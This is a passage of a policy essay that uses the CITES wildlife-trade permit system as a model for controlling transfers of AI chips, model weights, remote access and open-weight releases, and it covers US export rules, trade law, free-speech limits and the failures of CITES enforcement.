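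Participating states would use market access to enforce certification. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. After a transition period, a state might have to put these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A government that left enforcement to others, as governments are tempted to do in ordinary agreements, would risk losing its own market access. States would therefore have to coordinate with each other to avoid enforcing the rules.

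The design borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with a frontier industry would not have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. States without the expertise could have the new organisation monitor firms for them.

CITES uses a milder form of conditional market access for countries outside the treaty. Parties may trade with a non-member if its authorities issue documents comparable to CITES permits. Parties should accept these documents only if the Secretariat's current list includes the country's competent authorities and scientific institutions, or after consulting the Secretariat. A country can therefore keep trading without joining CITES, but it still needs scientists who make findings.

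| | Finding for each transfer | Certification of states | CITES rule for non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others judge | The risk from a particular transfer | The country's laws and regulators | Whether the papers and the bodies behind them are comparable |
| Result of failing | That transfer stops | The country loses access to participating markets | Parties refuse the papers |
| Main cost | Skilled testing each time | Inspecting national systems | Keeping an up-to-date list |
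| What it misses | Risks that build up over many transfers, unless scientists count them | A dangerous transfer from a well-run country | A body that exists but does poor work |

Certifying countries takes less work per transfer, but decertification is a broad penalty. Decertifying the United States or China would cut participating countries off from much of the world's AI, so their governments would look hard for a reason not to do it. A decision about one transfer is easier to make and to reverse. Certification is also a poor guide to a model's danger, because good regulators can approve a model that later turns out to be dangerous.

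The two approaches can be combined if states certify each other's finding bodies. A body would qualify if it was separate from the licensing office, had a legal right to evidence, published its reasons and let foreign scientists check a sample of its work. Other states would then accept its findings unless they had contrary data. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later, which would suit this arrangement. Poorer countries could share a body with their neighbours, as the CITES Parties recommend for scientific institutions.

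### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The United States would gain from a system that made other exporters honour its refusals. It would gain less from one that let foreign scientists question its approvals. Congress is moving towards a domestic regulator, but slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which comes closest to the CITES default.
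- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Foreign governments would then receive findings from a department that also promotes sales of American technology to them. Placing evaluators inside companies would improve access to evidence but would not resolve that conflict of interest.

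China has reason to distrust an American finding, because US chip controls aim to slow China's military and technological progress as well as to prevent accidents and terrorism. US officials who wanted to refuse a sale for strategic reasons would be tempted to present the refusal as a scientific finding, and Beijing would assume they had done so even when they had not. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese technical review that took industrial policy into account.

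The United States and China agreed to start discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Axios reported in September that the US had also announced a channel for AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that it appeared in no written statement from the talks.

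The two governments are still a long way from accepting each other's findings. A more realistic first step would be common tests for a danger that threatens both countries, such as models that help small groups make biological weapons. Scientists on both sides could run the tests on models with published weights, so neither would have to reveal secrets. Agreement on the results would not oblige either government to stop a transfer, but it would make a politically convenient finding easier to spot.

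States without frontier developers have the most to gain from reliable findings, because they buy models they cannot easily test. They also have the most reason to fear a system in which a few rich countries decide who is safe enough to receive AI. Critics of CITES who resent second-guessing by importers have a similar complaint. These states might accept findings more readily if a refusal came with reasons, a way to qualify later and supervised access in the meantime. They would also need seats on whatever body set the tests. Trager and colleagues recommend including them on a governing board for a related reason, to keep the organisation from serving outside political ends.

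### Trade law

A government that blocks a transfer may have to defend the decision under World Trade Organization rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally prohibits bans and restrictive licensing on exports of goods, including chips. Online access to a model is probably a service, so a parallel agreement with exceptions similar to GATT's would apply.

GATT has two relevant exceptions. Article XX(b) allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", as long as the government does not apply them as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as disguised protectionism. Article XXI allows a government to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that only the country concerned can judge whether this exception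 applies. A WTO panel disagreed in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, ruling that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly related to it.

A documented finding would help most under Article XX. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. It objected that the United States required essentially the same programme of every country, regardless of local conditions, and gave rejected countries no written reasons or chance to respond. The Appellate Body accepted a revised US scheme in 2001. Any plan to certify states could face the same objections, which is a good reason to put findings in writing and let the affected states respond.

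A finding matters less under the security exception, which gives governments more freedom, though it could still show that the danger was real. WTO law may have little effect in practice, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and a government that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing. A finding can also hurt the government that commissioned it. If the scientists conclude that a transfer adds little risk and the minister refuses it anyway, the buyer's lawyers will cite the finding to challenge the refusal.

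## What the permit would attach to

A CITES permit travels with a physical consignment. The goods can't be in two places at once, so the transfer is complete once they arrive and the permit is cancelled.

AI companies can transfer a dangerous capability abroad by shipping chips, which go through customs. They can also do it without going through customs, by sending a copy of a model's weights, letting foreigners use a model or rent chips over a network, or publishing the weights.

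### Chips sold to China

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to a physical shipment such as a crate of ginseng, and the United States already licenses their export. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below ceilings on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The TPP ceiling is 21,000, and an H200 comes to about 15,800.

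To get this treatment, the exporter must give BIS:

- the chip's specifications and the number of units already shipped to US customers
- evidence that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for the US market
- evidence that the combined TPP of that chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received
- confirmation that no military, military-intelligence or weapons-programme user will get the chips or remote access to them
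- a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran
- a description of the buyer's physical security
- a certificate from an independent laboratory.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal beyond its fee. Before each shipment leaves, it tests the chips or a sample that it picks itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule described these tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance measurements, such as TPP and memory bandwidth. The laboratory therefore does the work of the port inspector who counts the scars on a ginseng root to check its age, while nobody does the work of the scientists who decided that five years was old enough.

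The 50% cap has a different basis from a CITES quota, though both limit exports. BIS wants the cap to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking America's. A company that has sold 200,000 H200s in the United States could export up to 100,000 to China. If its American sales doubled, its cap would double too, even though the chips would be no safer.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, so they must first enter the country, where they are subject to a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The law firm suggests that the duty lets the government collect the 25% of revenue that President Trump had demanded without breaking a ban on charging for licences. Routing the chips through the United States also allows an American laboratory to test each shipment.

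A risk finding could be added to the list. Scientists would not have to study each of the about 100 extra applications BIS expected a year. As with ginseng, a single finding could cover a type of chip, and it could limit each recipient's total. BIS could then check applications against that finding.

### Chips rented from a data centre

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may be able to rent them in a third country. BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025 BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could still require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries,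 as A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* explains.

The November 2026 rule goes much further. It aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while BIS collects comments until January.

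The licence requirement still attaches to the chips, and BIS did not declare rented computing to be an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. At 40% efficiency, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could hold dozens of copies of a 3-trillion-parameter model in memory. The threshold therefore limits the training of new frontier models much more than the use of existing ones.

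An operator can also come to need a licence after its chips have arrived. Suppose a data centre in Thailand starts out serving local banks and later rents most of its chips to a Chinese AI company. If the volume is above the threshold, the operator then needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. By contrast, nobody has to renew a CITES export permit when the buyer finds a new use for the goods.

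An applicant's evidence would mostly concern who owns the customers and how much computing they get, but one exemption depends on what the chips compute. It covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not consider these systems the same kind of threat. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent can avoid that requirement if the exporter files reports.

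BIS justifies these rules by what the resulting models could do, such as design weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. But neither rule appears to require anyone to measure what a particular model can do. A data centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but can tell little from this about how dangerous the customer's model is.

A risk finding could fill that gap through a licence condition. A customer that trained a model above a stated size would have to let testers examine it, and the operator would cut off any customer that refused. This would work better for rented chips than for chips sold outright, since a seller can't cut off access to chips it has already sold.

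The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips are never exported. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act in June that would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. These voluntary reports could help investigators, but there would be no permit that could depend on a risk finding.

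### A copy of the weights

Transfers of closed weights are the hardest to undo, and they are now the least regulated. Now that the January 2025 control-list entry is gone, closed weights generally need a licence only when another control covers them.

General export-control criteria fit these models badly. As Brockmann explains for SIPRI, software can be controlled if it was specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Controls on technology apply only to information "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide a missile could meet these tests, but a general model that writes code and answers homework questions probably would not, even if it could also break into a power grid. BIS can still control an unlisted model because of its buyer or intended use, or by sending the developer a letter, as it did to Anthropic.

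The January chip rule still places some conditions on weights. If a Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to any user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS approves. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on H200s, since publication gives everyone the weights. BIS may not have intended this. If the company published the model anyway, BIS could refuse it more chips but could not get the weights back.

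A 1.5-terabyte file of weights crosses a 10-gigabit connection in 20 minutes, with no physical shipment to inspect. A permit could identify the file by its digital fingerprint and name the one site allowed to hold it. An auditor would then know what should be on the server, but could not tell whether another copy existed elsewhere. Similarly, an operator can prove that it erased a particular disk, but not that nobody copied the disk first.

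A permit's expiry date is hard to enforce if the recipient is dishonest. It is easier to enforce when a developer sends a copy to its own data centre abroad, because the company still answers to the government that issued the permit. The developer could encrypt the file and have the servers fetch a key from the United States each time they start the model. Withholding the key would then disable the copy, unless someone had already extracted the unencrypted weights from a running machine. Testers would have to judge how hard that extraction was, and a finding could make the key arrangement a condition of the permit.

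Without such an arrangement, the risk finding has to be right before the first copy of the model leaves the country. A later permit for another recipient still serves some purpose, because each additional site gives thieves another chance to steal the model, but a second permit for the same recipient and the same model serves almost none.

### Using a model over the internet

When a customer in Paris uses an American model, the prompt goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the model's weights don't move. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as the central difficulty, since export controls are based on the assumption that a controlled item moves from one jurisdiction to another.

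Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated access to a model as an export in his June letter to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither of his legal grounds, the interim-controls power and the military-intelligence rule, establishes that such access is an export.

The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Letting someone work directly on the weights, however, probably is a release.

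BIS's earlier opinions also support the critics' case. According to Wiley, the bureau had repeatedly said that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows this freedom for some data centres but doesn't abolish it.

The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. US rules exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. By that logic, the possibility of distillation alone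 should not make every prompt an export.

The comparison is legally sound but only partly answers the worry. Distillation is a reason to watch for customers who send millions of systematic queries, but a poor reason to cut off a Canadian programmer who sends fifty.

Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon component. Release would not be in dispute, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

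Another option would be sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. Sanctions law rests on a different statute, which protects "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech has raised a similar argument in its lawsuit over Fable.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing regulations, at least for foreigners inside the United States, but no court appears to have ruled on the question. A permit requirement that depended on the word "release" would therefore be open to legal challenge from the first time a permit was refused. Congress could settle the question by making access to listed models a controlled activity in its own right. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill, is meant to bring remote access under export-control law, but its status in early December 2026 is unclear.

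BIS could regulate access to a model indirectly if the model runs abroad on American chips. Under the January rule, exporters of H200s must verify that buyers who rent out computing will not give a banned military user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS could attach similar conditions about safeguards to other chip licences, but these would not cover models that run in the United States.

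The practical case for a permit is much stronger than the legal one because the developer can withdraw access, as Anthropic did in June. A finding could cover a model, a set of safeguards and a class of users for six months, so nobody would need a permit for each prompt. Officials could tighten the conditions or end the permit when testers found a new way around the safeguards.

The evidence would have to include the developer's identity checks. In June, Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so a permit that distinguished between countries would have been useless to it. Reddie points out that this kind of control turns companies into gatekeepers who must judge the intentions of users they earn money from. That is a reason to base a finding on tests and inspected logs rather than on a company's promise to be careful.

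Withdrawal also has limits, because it stops only future answers. A hacker keeps any exploit the model has already written, and a laboratory keeps any model it has trained on its earlier answers. A permit should therefore limit how much a new customer can do in the first weeks, before anyone has had time to notice misuse.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is a single transfer to every country, so a risk finding would have to assume that the most dangerous user would get the model.

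The usual export-control exemption for published material is sensible for textbooks and ordinary programs, but it creates an odd incentive for model weights. Under the 2025 US rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send a sufficiently large closed model to a single laboratory in many countries, but not to publish the same model worldwide. Reddie notes that open-weight models were exempt because nobody can practically contain them after publication. However, the developer can still contain them until it uploads the file.

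*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary review of frontier models exempts US companies' open-weight models. If so, officials may spend weeks reviewing a model that its developer could quickly shut off, while not reviewing open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

A Tech Policy Press article argues against this exemption. Some administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and an industry campaign had responded by defending open models. The article agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That position is compatible with requiring a risk finding before release, as long as most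 models can pass.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the upload. Large clusters are another, because serving a published model to millions of people or retraining it extensively takes many chips. Cloud companies that host published models could also keep filters on them. Controls on clusters and cloud hosting would not stop a small group from running a published model on a handful of its own chips.

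A rule for uploads would have some precedent. US regulations already keep some published encryption source code under export control until its publisher has told officials where to find it. For AI, the publisher would have to notify officials before publication, early enough for the model to be tested. Officials could also refuse a permit because defenders had not yet fixed the flaws that the model could find, then reconsider three months later.

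### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits an official's power to forbid publication. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, is unconstitutional, but nobody knows whether model weights count as speech.

The closest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he had written. The State Department refused him permission to export the source code or an academic paper about it. Lawfare recounts that Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that both the paper and the code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide it.

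Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limits on transmitting weights concern what the weights do, not what they express, because weights generally express nothing. The argument relies on the fact that programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, while no one can read trillions of weights. The article adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

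Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, by showing that a restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The essay accepts that regulation is possible but calls for lawmakers to be precise about what they are regulating.

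The argument from function seems much stronger for a law that covers only measured abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, than for one that lets officials refuse a permit because of a model's political opinions. A written finding would help the government because a judge could see which ability the scientists had tested and whether the refusal depended on anything else.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing regime for weights should have First Amendment protections built in from the start, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech. American courts developed a standard set of these protections in film censorship cases in the 1960s. Under these, officials must have clear criteria and decide quickly, the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the government must prove that its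 refusal is justified.

A good permit requirement would have clear criteria and deadlines anyway. Lutnick's June letter would have done badly on most of these points. But CITES and free speech law conflict on the burden of proof, because the CITES default counts doubt and delay against the exporter, while free speech law counts them against the government. The default that makes most sense for an irreversible transfer is therefore the one American judges would be least likely to accept if the permit applied to publication.

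As a compromise that might survive in court, the law could impose a short hold on publishing listed models, perhaps 30 days, and require the developer to give testers access during that time. If the scientists found a significant added risk, the government would have to defend that finding before a judge to extend the hold. The developer could publish if the scientists found no such risk, or if they had not finished and could not persuade the judge to give them longer. This would protect the public less than a strict CITES rule, since some dangerous models would be published while the evidence was still unclear.

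The hold should not cover research papers about the model, which are plainly speech. Private sales of closed weights to a foreign company raise weaker free speech objections than publication does, so the stricter default could still apply to them.

### How often a permit can work

What a permit can do depends on what officials can still change after they have granted it.

| Transfer | What officials can still do | When a permit can govern it |
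|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Refuse the next shipment | At every shipment |
| Chips rented | Order the data centre to end the service | For as long as the service runs |
| Online access to a model | Have the developer cut off users or tighten safeguards | For as long as the service runs |
| Closed weights, developer controls the keys | Have the developer withhold the keys | Repeatedly, until someone extracts the weights |
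| Closed weights, recipient has full control | Refuse other recipients and later models | Once for each recipient and model |
| Published weights | Nothing that affects existing copies | Once, before publication |

Officials can learn from their mistakes with the first four. If testers discover in March that a January finding was too optimistic, officials can set stricter terms for the next shipment or the next month of access. They can refuse publication repeatedly, but if they approve it, they can't tighten the terms once the material is published.

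Governments cannot use permits to control the copying of weights that are already public or the reuse of answers that a customer already has. They also have no direct authority over what a foreign developer publishes on foreign servers. Beijing, but not Washington, could have made Moonshot apply for permission to release Kimi K3.1 Pro before the weights went online on November 4.

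## Enforcement: what CITES misses and what an AI gate would miss

A permit requirement is only as good as the chance that somebody notices goods moving without a permit, or with one the exporter got by lying. CITES has no inspectors of its own, so it relies on national customs officers and police to watch the borders. The treaty's committees check on governments mostly through paperwork.

### How CITES checks its members

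A government that fails without good reason to send the Secretariat its annual trade report for three years in a row can lose its trade in all listed species. In February 2025 the Standing Committee, the group of governments that oversees compliance between conferences, told the Secretariat to look into six countries on these grounds, including the Bahamas, Mali and Samoa (CITES, 2025). New Zealand explained on Samoa's behalf that staff changes had delayed its reports.

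The Secretariat also grades each country's laws under the National Legislation Project. CITES requires these laws to name a Management Authority and a Scientific Authority, prohibit trade that breaks the treaty, punish it, and let officials confiscate the goods. In May 2025, 119 Parties (64%) had laws that generally met these requirements and 46 (25%) were one grade below, according to *Implementing CITES in National Legislation* (2025), a set of slides hosted by the Convention on Migratory Species (CMS). The other 20 Parties had weaker laws or no grade, fifty years after CITES took effect.

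Countries with bad grades face consequences, but slowly. At the February meeting the committee recommended that all Parties stop commercial trade with Comoros, Lebanon and Mongolia unless those countries acted on their laws within 60 days. It also gave nine other countries a first formal warning. Oman asked the committee to lift an existing suspension, which it said was hurting its health sector. Oman had passed a law but not the regulations needed to apply it, and the committee rejected the request by seven votes to five.

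The Review of Significant Trade deals with a different failure, a country that exports a species without a sound non-detriment finding. It works on pairs of one species and one country:

1. After each conference, a UN monitoring centre analyses the trade records for worrying patterns. The Animals Committee or the Plants Committee then picks the pairs to review.
2. The Secretariat writes to the exporting country, explains why the committee picked it, and asks how it knows that its exports do no harm.
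3. The committee drops the pairs that cause little concern. Countries in the remaining cases get recommendations with deadlines, often a cautious interim quota first and population surveys later.
4. If a country does not follow the recommendations, the Standing Committee can recommend that every other Party refuse that species from that country.

The process had 90 cases in February 2025. Fourteen of them, all involving animals, came from the round that began after the November 2022 conference. By the February meeting, more than two years later, the committee had released one of the 14 and requested zero export quotas in five, including oceanic whitetip sharks from Kenya and Yemen. Most of the countries were due to submit their next progress report to a meeting in 2026. So the process can stop exports on paper within about two years, but it takes three or more to find out whether a country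 has learned to make a proper finding.

Some cases last much longer. The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced a moratorium on grey parrot exports in November 2017. In February 2025 the committee renewed its suspension and was still asking for a legal act to put the moratorium into effect. Meanwhile, conservation groups reported large consignments of parrots leaving from one regional airport.

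A 2016 redesign was meant to make the review faster and more transparent. The committees that proposed the changes admitted in CITES's *Evaluation of the Review of Significant Trade* (2016) that the hardest part of their task was assessing whether the review worked.

### Wild animals with captive-bred papers

Captive-bred animals face lighter rules than wild ones because selling them should not shrink the wild population. The one-letter source code on the permit therefore determines how much scrutiny a shipment gets. Falsely declaring wild animals as captive-bred also helps to hide the trade from the Review of Significant Trade, since the analysis used to pick cases covers only specimens declared as wild, ranched or of unknown or unreported origin. CITES has a separate review for animals declared as captive-bred, which had 14 open cases in early 2025.

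In the classic study, *Wildlife laundering through breeding farms*, Lyons and Natusch (2011) examined the trade in green pythons. They surveyed traders in three Indonesian provinces between September 2009 and April 2011, recorded more than 4,200 snakes taken illegally from the wild, and traced many of them to breeding farms in Jakarta that exported pythons as captive-bred. They estimated that at least 80% of the green pythons Indonesia exported each year came from the wild. As a cheap remedy, they proposed requiring exporters to hand over the eggshell with each young snake. The study covers one species and is fifteen years old, so the 80% is not a reliable rate for farmed wildlife in general.

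The trade in Cambodian long-tailed macaques is a current case, and a more lucrative one because laboratories buy the animals for drug and vaccine research. Five of Cambodia's six registered breeding farms reported births that were "disproportionately high relative to what is considered biologically possible", according to Mongabay's *CITES Secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025). Checking this takes no fieldwork, because a female macaque has at most about one infant a year. If a farm with 1,000 breeding females reports 1,500 births, it is either miscounting or buying in monkeys.

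In February 2025, the Secretariat wanted to suspend trade. Japan, speaking for the Asian members, called that premature. Canada, China, the United States and an American association for biomedical research agreed that the decision should wait, and the committee postponed it. Cambodia reasonably objected that the figures came from a third party and nobody had checked them with its officials, but several of the governments that wanted to wait also have laboratories that use the monkeys.

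*Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Cambodia received six recommendations in November 2025, and that a year later the CITES Secretariat could not confirm that the country had fully carried out any of them. Cambodia sent five sample export permits when asked for copies of all of them. It was still restocking farms from the wild without population surveys, and appeared to think that monkeys caught in public areas did not count as wild. The neck tags that identify each monkey should be destroyed at export, but officials often found them tied loosely to the cages, where someone could reuse them. A plan to replace the tags with microchips had slipped from 2026 to 2028. The Secretariat concluded that it "cannot confirm or rule out the occurrence of fraud or corruption", and Cambodia's agriculture ministry answered that "unproven claims do not constitute fact".

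US prosecutors had tried to prove a similar claim. In 2022, after a five-year investigation, they indicted Cambodian officials for allegedly helping to pass off wild monkeys as captive-bred. In 2024, a Miami jury acquitted the one official who stood trial. Corrupt permits are hard to prosecute because the permits themselves are genuine. In Guinea, police arrested the former head of the national CITES office in 2015 over fraudulent export permits, after traders had sent chimpanzees to China as captive-bred even though Guinea had no known facility for breeding them. CITES had recommended a halt to all of Guinea's commercial trade in listed species in 2013, and the halt was still in place in February 2025.

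### Exports that continue after a ban

Traders in Hong Kong sell dried seahorses for traditional medicine. For *Global seahorse trade defies export bans under CITES action and national legislation* (2019), Foster, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 220 of them about their supplies in 2016 and 2017. By then, every country that had historically exported large numbers either banned the trade or was under a CITES suspension. Thailand, once the source of about three-quarters of wild dried seahorses, had stopped exports in January 2016. Yet the researchers estimated from the interviews that 95% of Hong Kong's dried seahorses came from countries with bans.

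That figure is based on what traders said, and no one tested where the animals came from, but a trader has little reason to invent an illegal source. According to the researchers, the bans failed because trawlers catch seahorses by accident while fishing for other things, so the supply exists whether or not exports are legal.

The compliance process may even have encouraged bans of this kind. *Holding governments accountable for their commitments* (Foster and Vincent, 2021) examined three rounds of the Review of Significant Trade, which covered eight seahorse species and 78 countries. Many countries sent little or no information, and only four received recommendations. Some large exporters got out of the review by declaring export suspensions that proved unreliable. A government that promises to export nothing has no finding to justify, and CITES had no routine way to check whether exports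 had stopped.

Trade records sometimes reveal smuggling, though a mismatch between them is only a lead. Hong Kong reported that its seahorse trade with Mexico rose from 200 kg to 900 kg between 2009 and 2011, the equivalent of 250,000 animals, according to Dialogue Earth. Mexico never reported those exports to CITES or explained the difference. In February 2025 New Zealand pointed to large gaps between two sets of figures for shark products going from Ecuador to Peru. Foster, Wiswedel and Vincent (2016), in *Opportunities and challenges for analysis of wildlife trade using CITES data*, urged governments to record every shipment, name the species and state the units, because an entry of "500" is useless if readers can't tell whether it means animals or kilograms.

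DNA tests can identify species in trade without relying on paperwork. Cardeñosa and colleagues (2022), in *Two-thirds of species in the global shark fin trade are threatened with extinction*, tested 9,820 trimmings from fins on sale in Hong Kong between 2014 and 2018. They found 86 species, 61 of them threatened. A trimming shows the species but not whether the fin had a permit, so a survey like this has to be compared with export records. Those records are sparse for the oceanic whitetip. New Zealand told the Standing Committee in February 2025 that no country had published a finding to support trade in the species, and the committee asked seven countries for details of their catches and of how they had made their findings.

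The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Wildlife Crime Report 2024*, the broadest survey, draws on more than 140,000 seizures from 2015 to 2021, involving about 4,000 species. It finds no grounds for confidence that trafficking as a whole is falling, though it reports real progress on elephants and rhinos. Seizure counts are hard to interpret because a country that hires more inspectors will appear to have more crime. The true size of the trade is also unknown. The Swedish news report *Handeln med vilda djur minst dubbelt så stor som tidigare beräknat* (Johansson, 2026) describes a new study estimating that international wildlife trade is at least twice as large as previously thought.

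### Signs that the controls help

The trade in live seahorses for aquariums also provides some of the better evidence in the treaty's favour. Foster, Justason and colleagues (2022) found in *CITES makes a measurable difference to the trade in live marine fishes* that reported live exports from the main trading countries fell after the listing and again after the Review of Significant Trade, to 7% of historic levels. Almost all live seahorses in trade now come from captive stock at least two generations removed from the wild.

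These figures cover only declared exports, so in principle some of the fall could be due to smuggling, or to wild animals traded with false papers, as in the python trade. The researchers suspect that the controls worked because the live trade is small and each animal is valuable. They call the gain tiny compared with the trade in dried seahorses, and nobody knows how it has affected seahorses in the wild.

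Even when a species recovers, it is hard to tell how much its CITES listing helped. The vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, had fallen to around 10,000 animals by the 1960s and now numbers in the hundreds of thousands. CITES has listed it since 1975, but the Andean countries had already signed their own treaty to protect it in 1969, and villages later gained the right to shear live animals and sell the wool. Comparing listed species with unlisted ones doesn't isolate the effect of listing either, because governments tend to list the species that are already doing worst.

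Foster argues in Mongabay's *Seahorse trade continues despite export bans, study finds* (2019) that an imperfect legal trade is often easier to improve than a black market. A licensed exporter keeps records and can lose its licence. This favours an AI gate that approves most transfers with conditions.

### The same gaps in AI

Each weakness in wildlife enforcement has a rough counterpart in AI. The matches are inferences, and they get looser towards the bottom of the table.

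| Gap in wildlife trade | AI counterpart | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals declared as captive-bred | False statements about the buyer or the intended use | Orders too large for the declared business |
| Exports that continue after a ban | Chips that reach a banned buyer through another country | Surveys of resale markets, checks on where chips are |
| Corruptly obtained permits | Licences obtained through front companies | Ownership and payment records |
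| Imports with no matching export | Chips that leave one country's records and never enter another's | Matching serial numbers |
| Fins nobody can identify by eye | A model trained on another model's answers | Account logs at the company whose model was copied |
| Poaching | Theft of model weights | Security logs, if the thief leaves traces |

### Chips that end up in the wrong country

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for CNAS, a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, much of it press reports and resale listings.

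At around $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.2 billion. They could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, but only if one buyer had put them all in a single cluster, which is very unlikely for smuggled chips.

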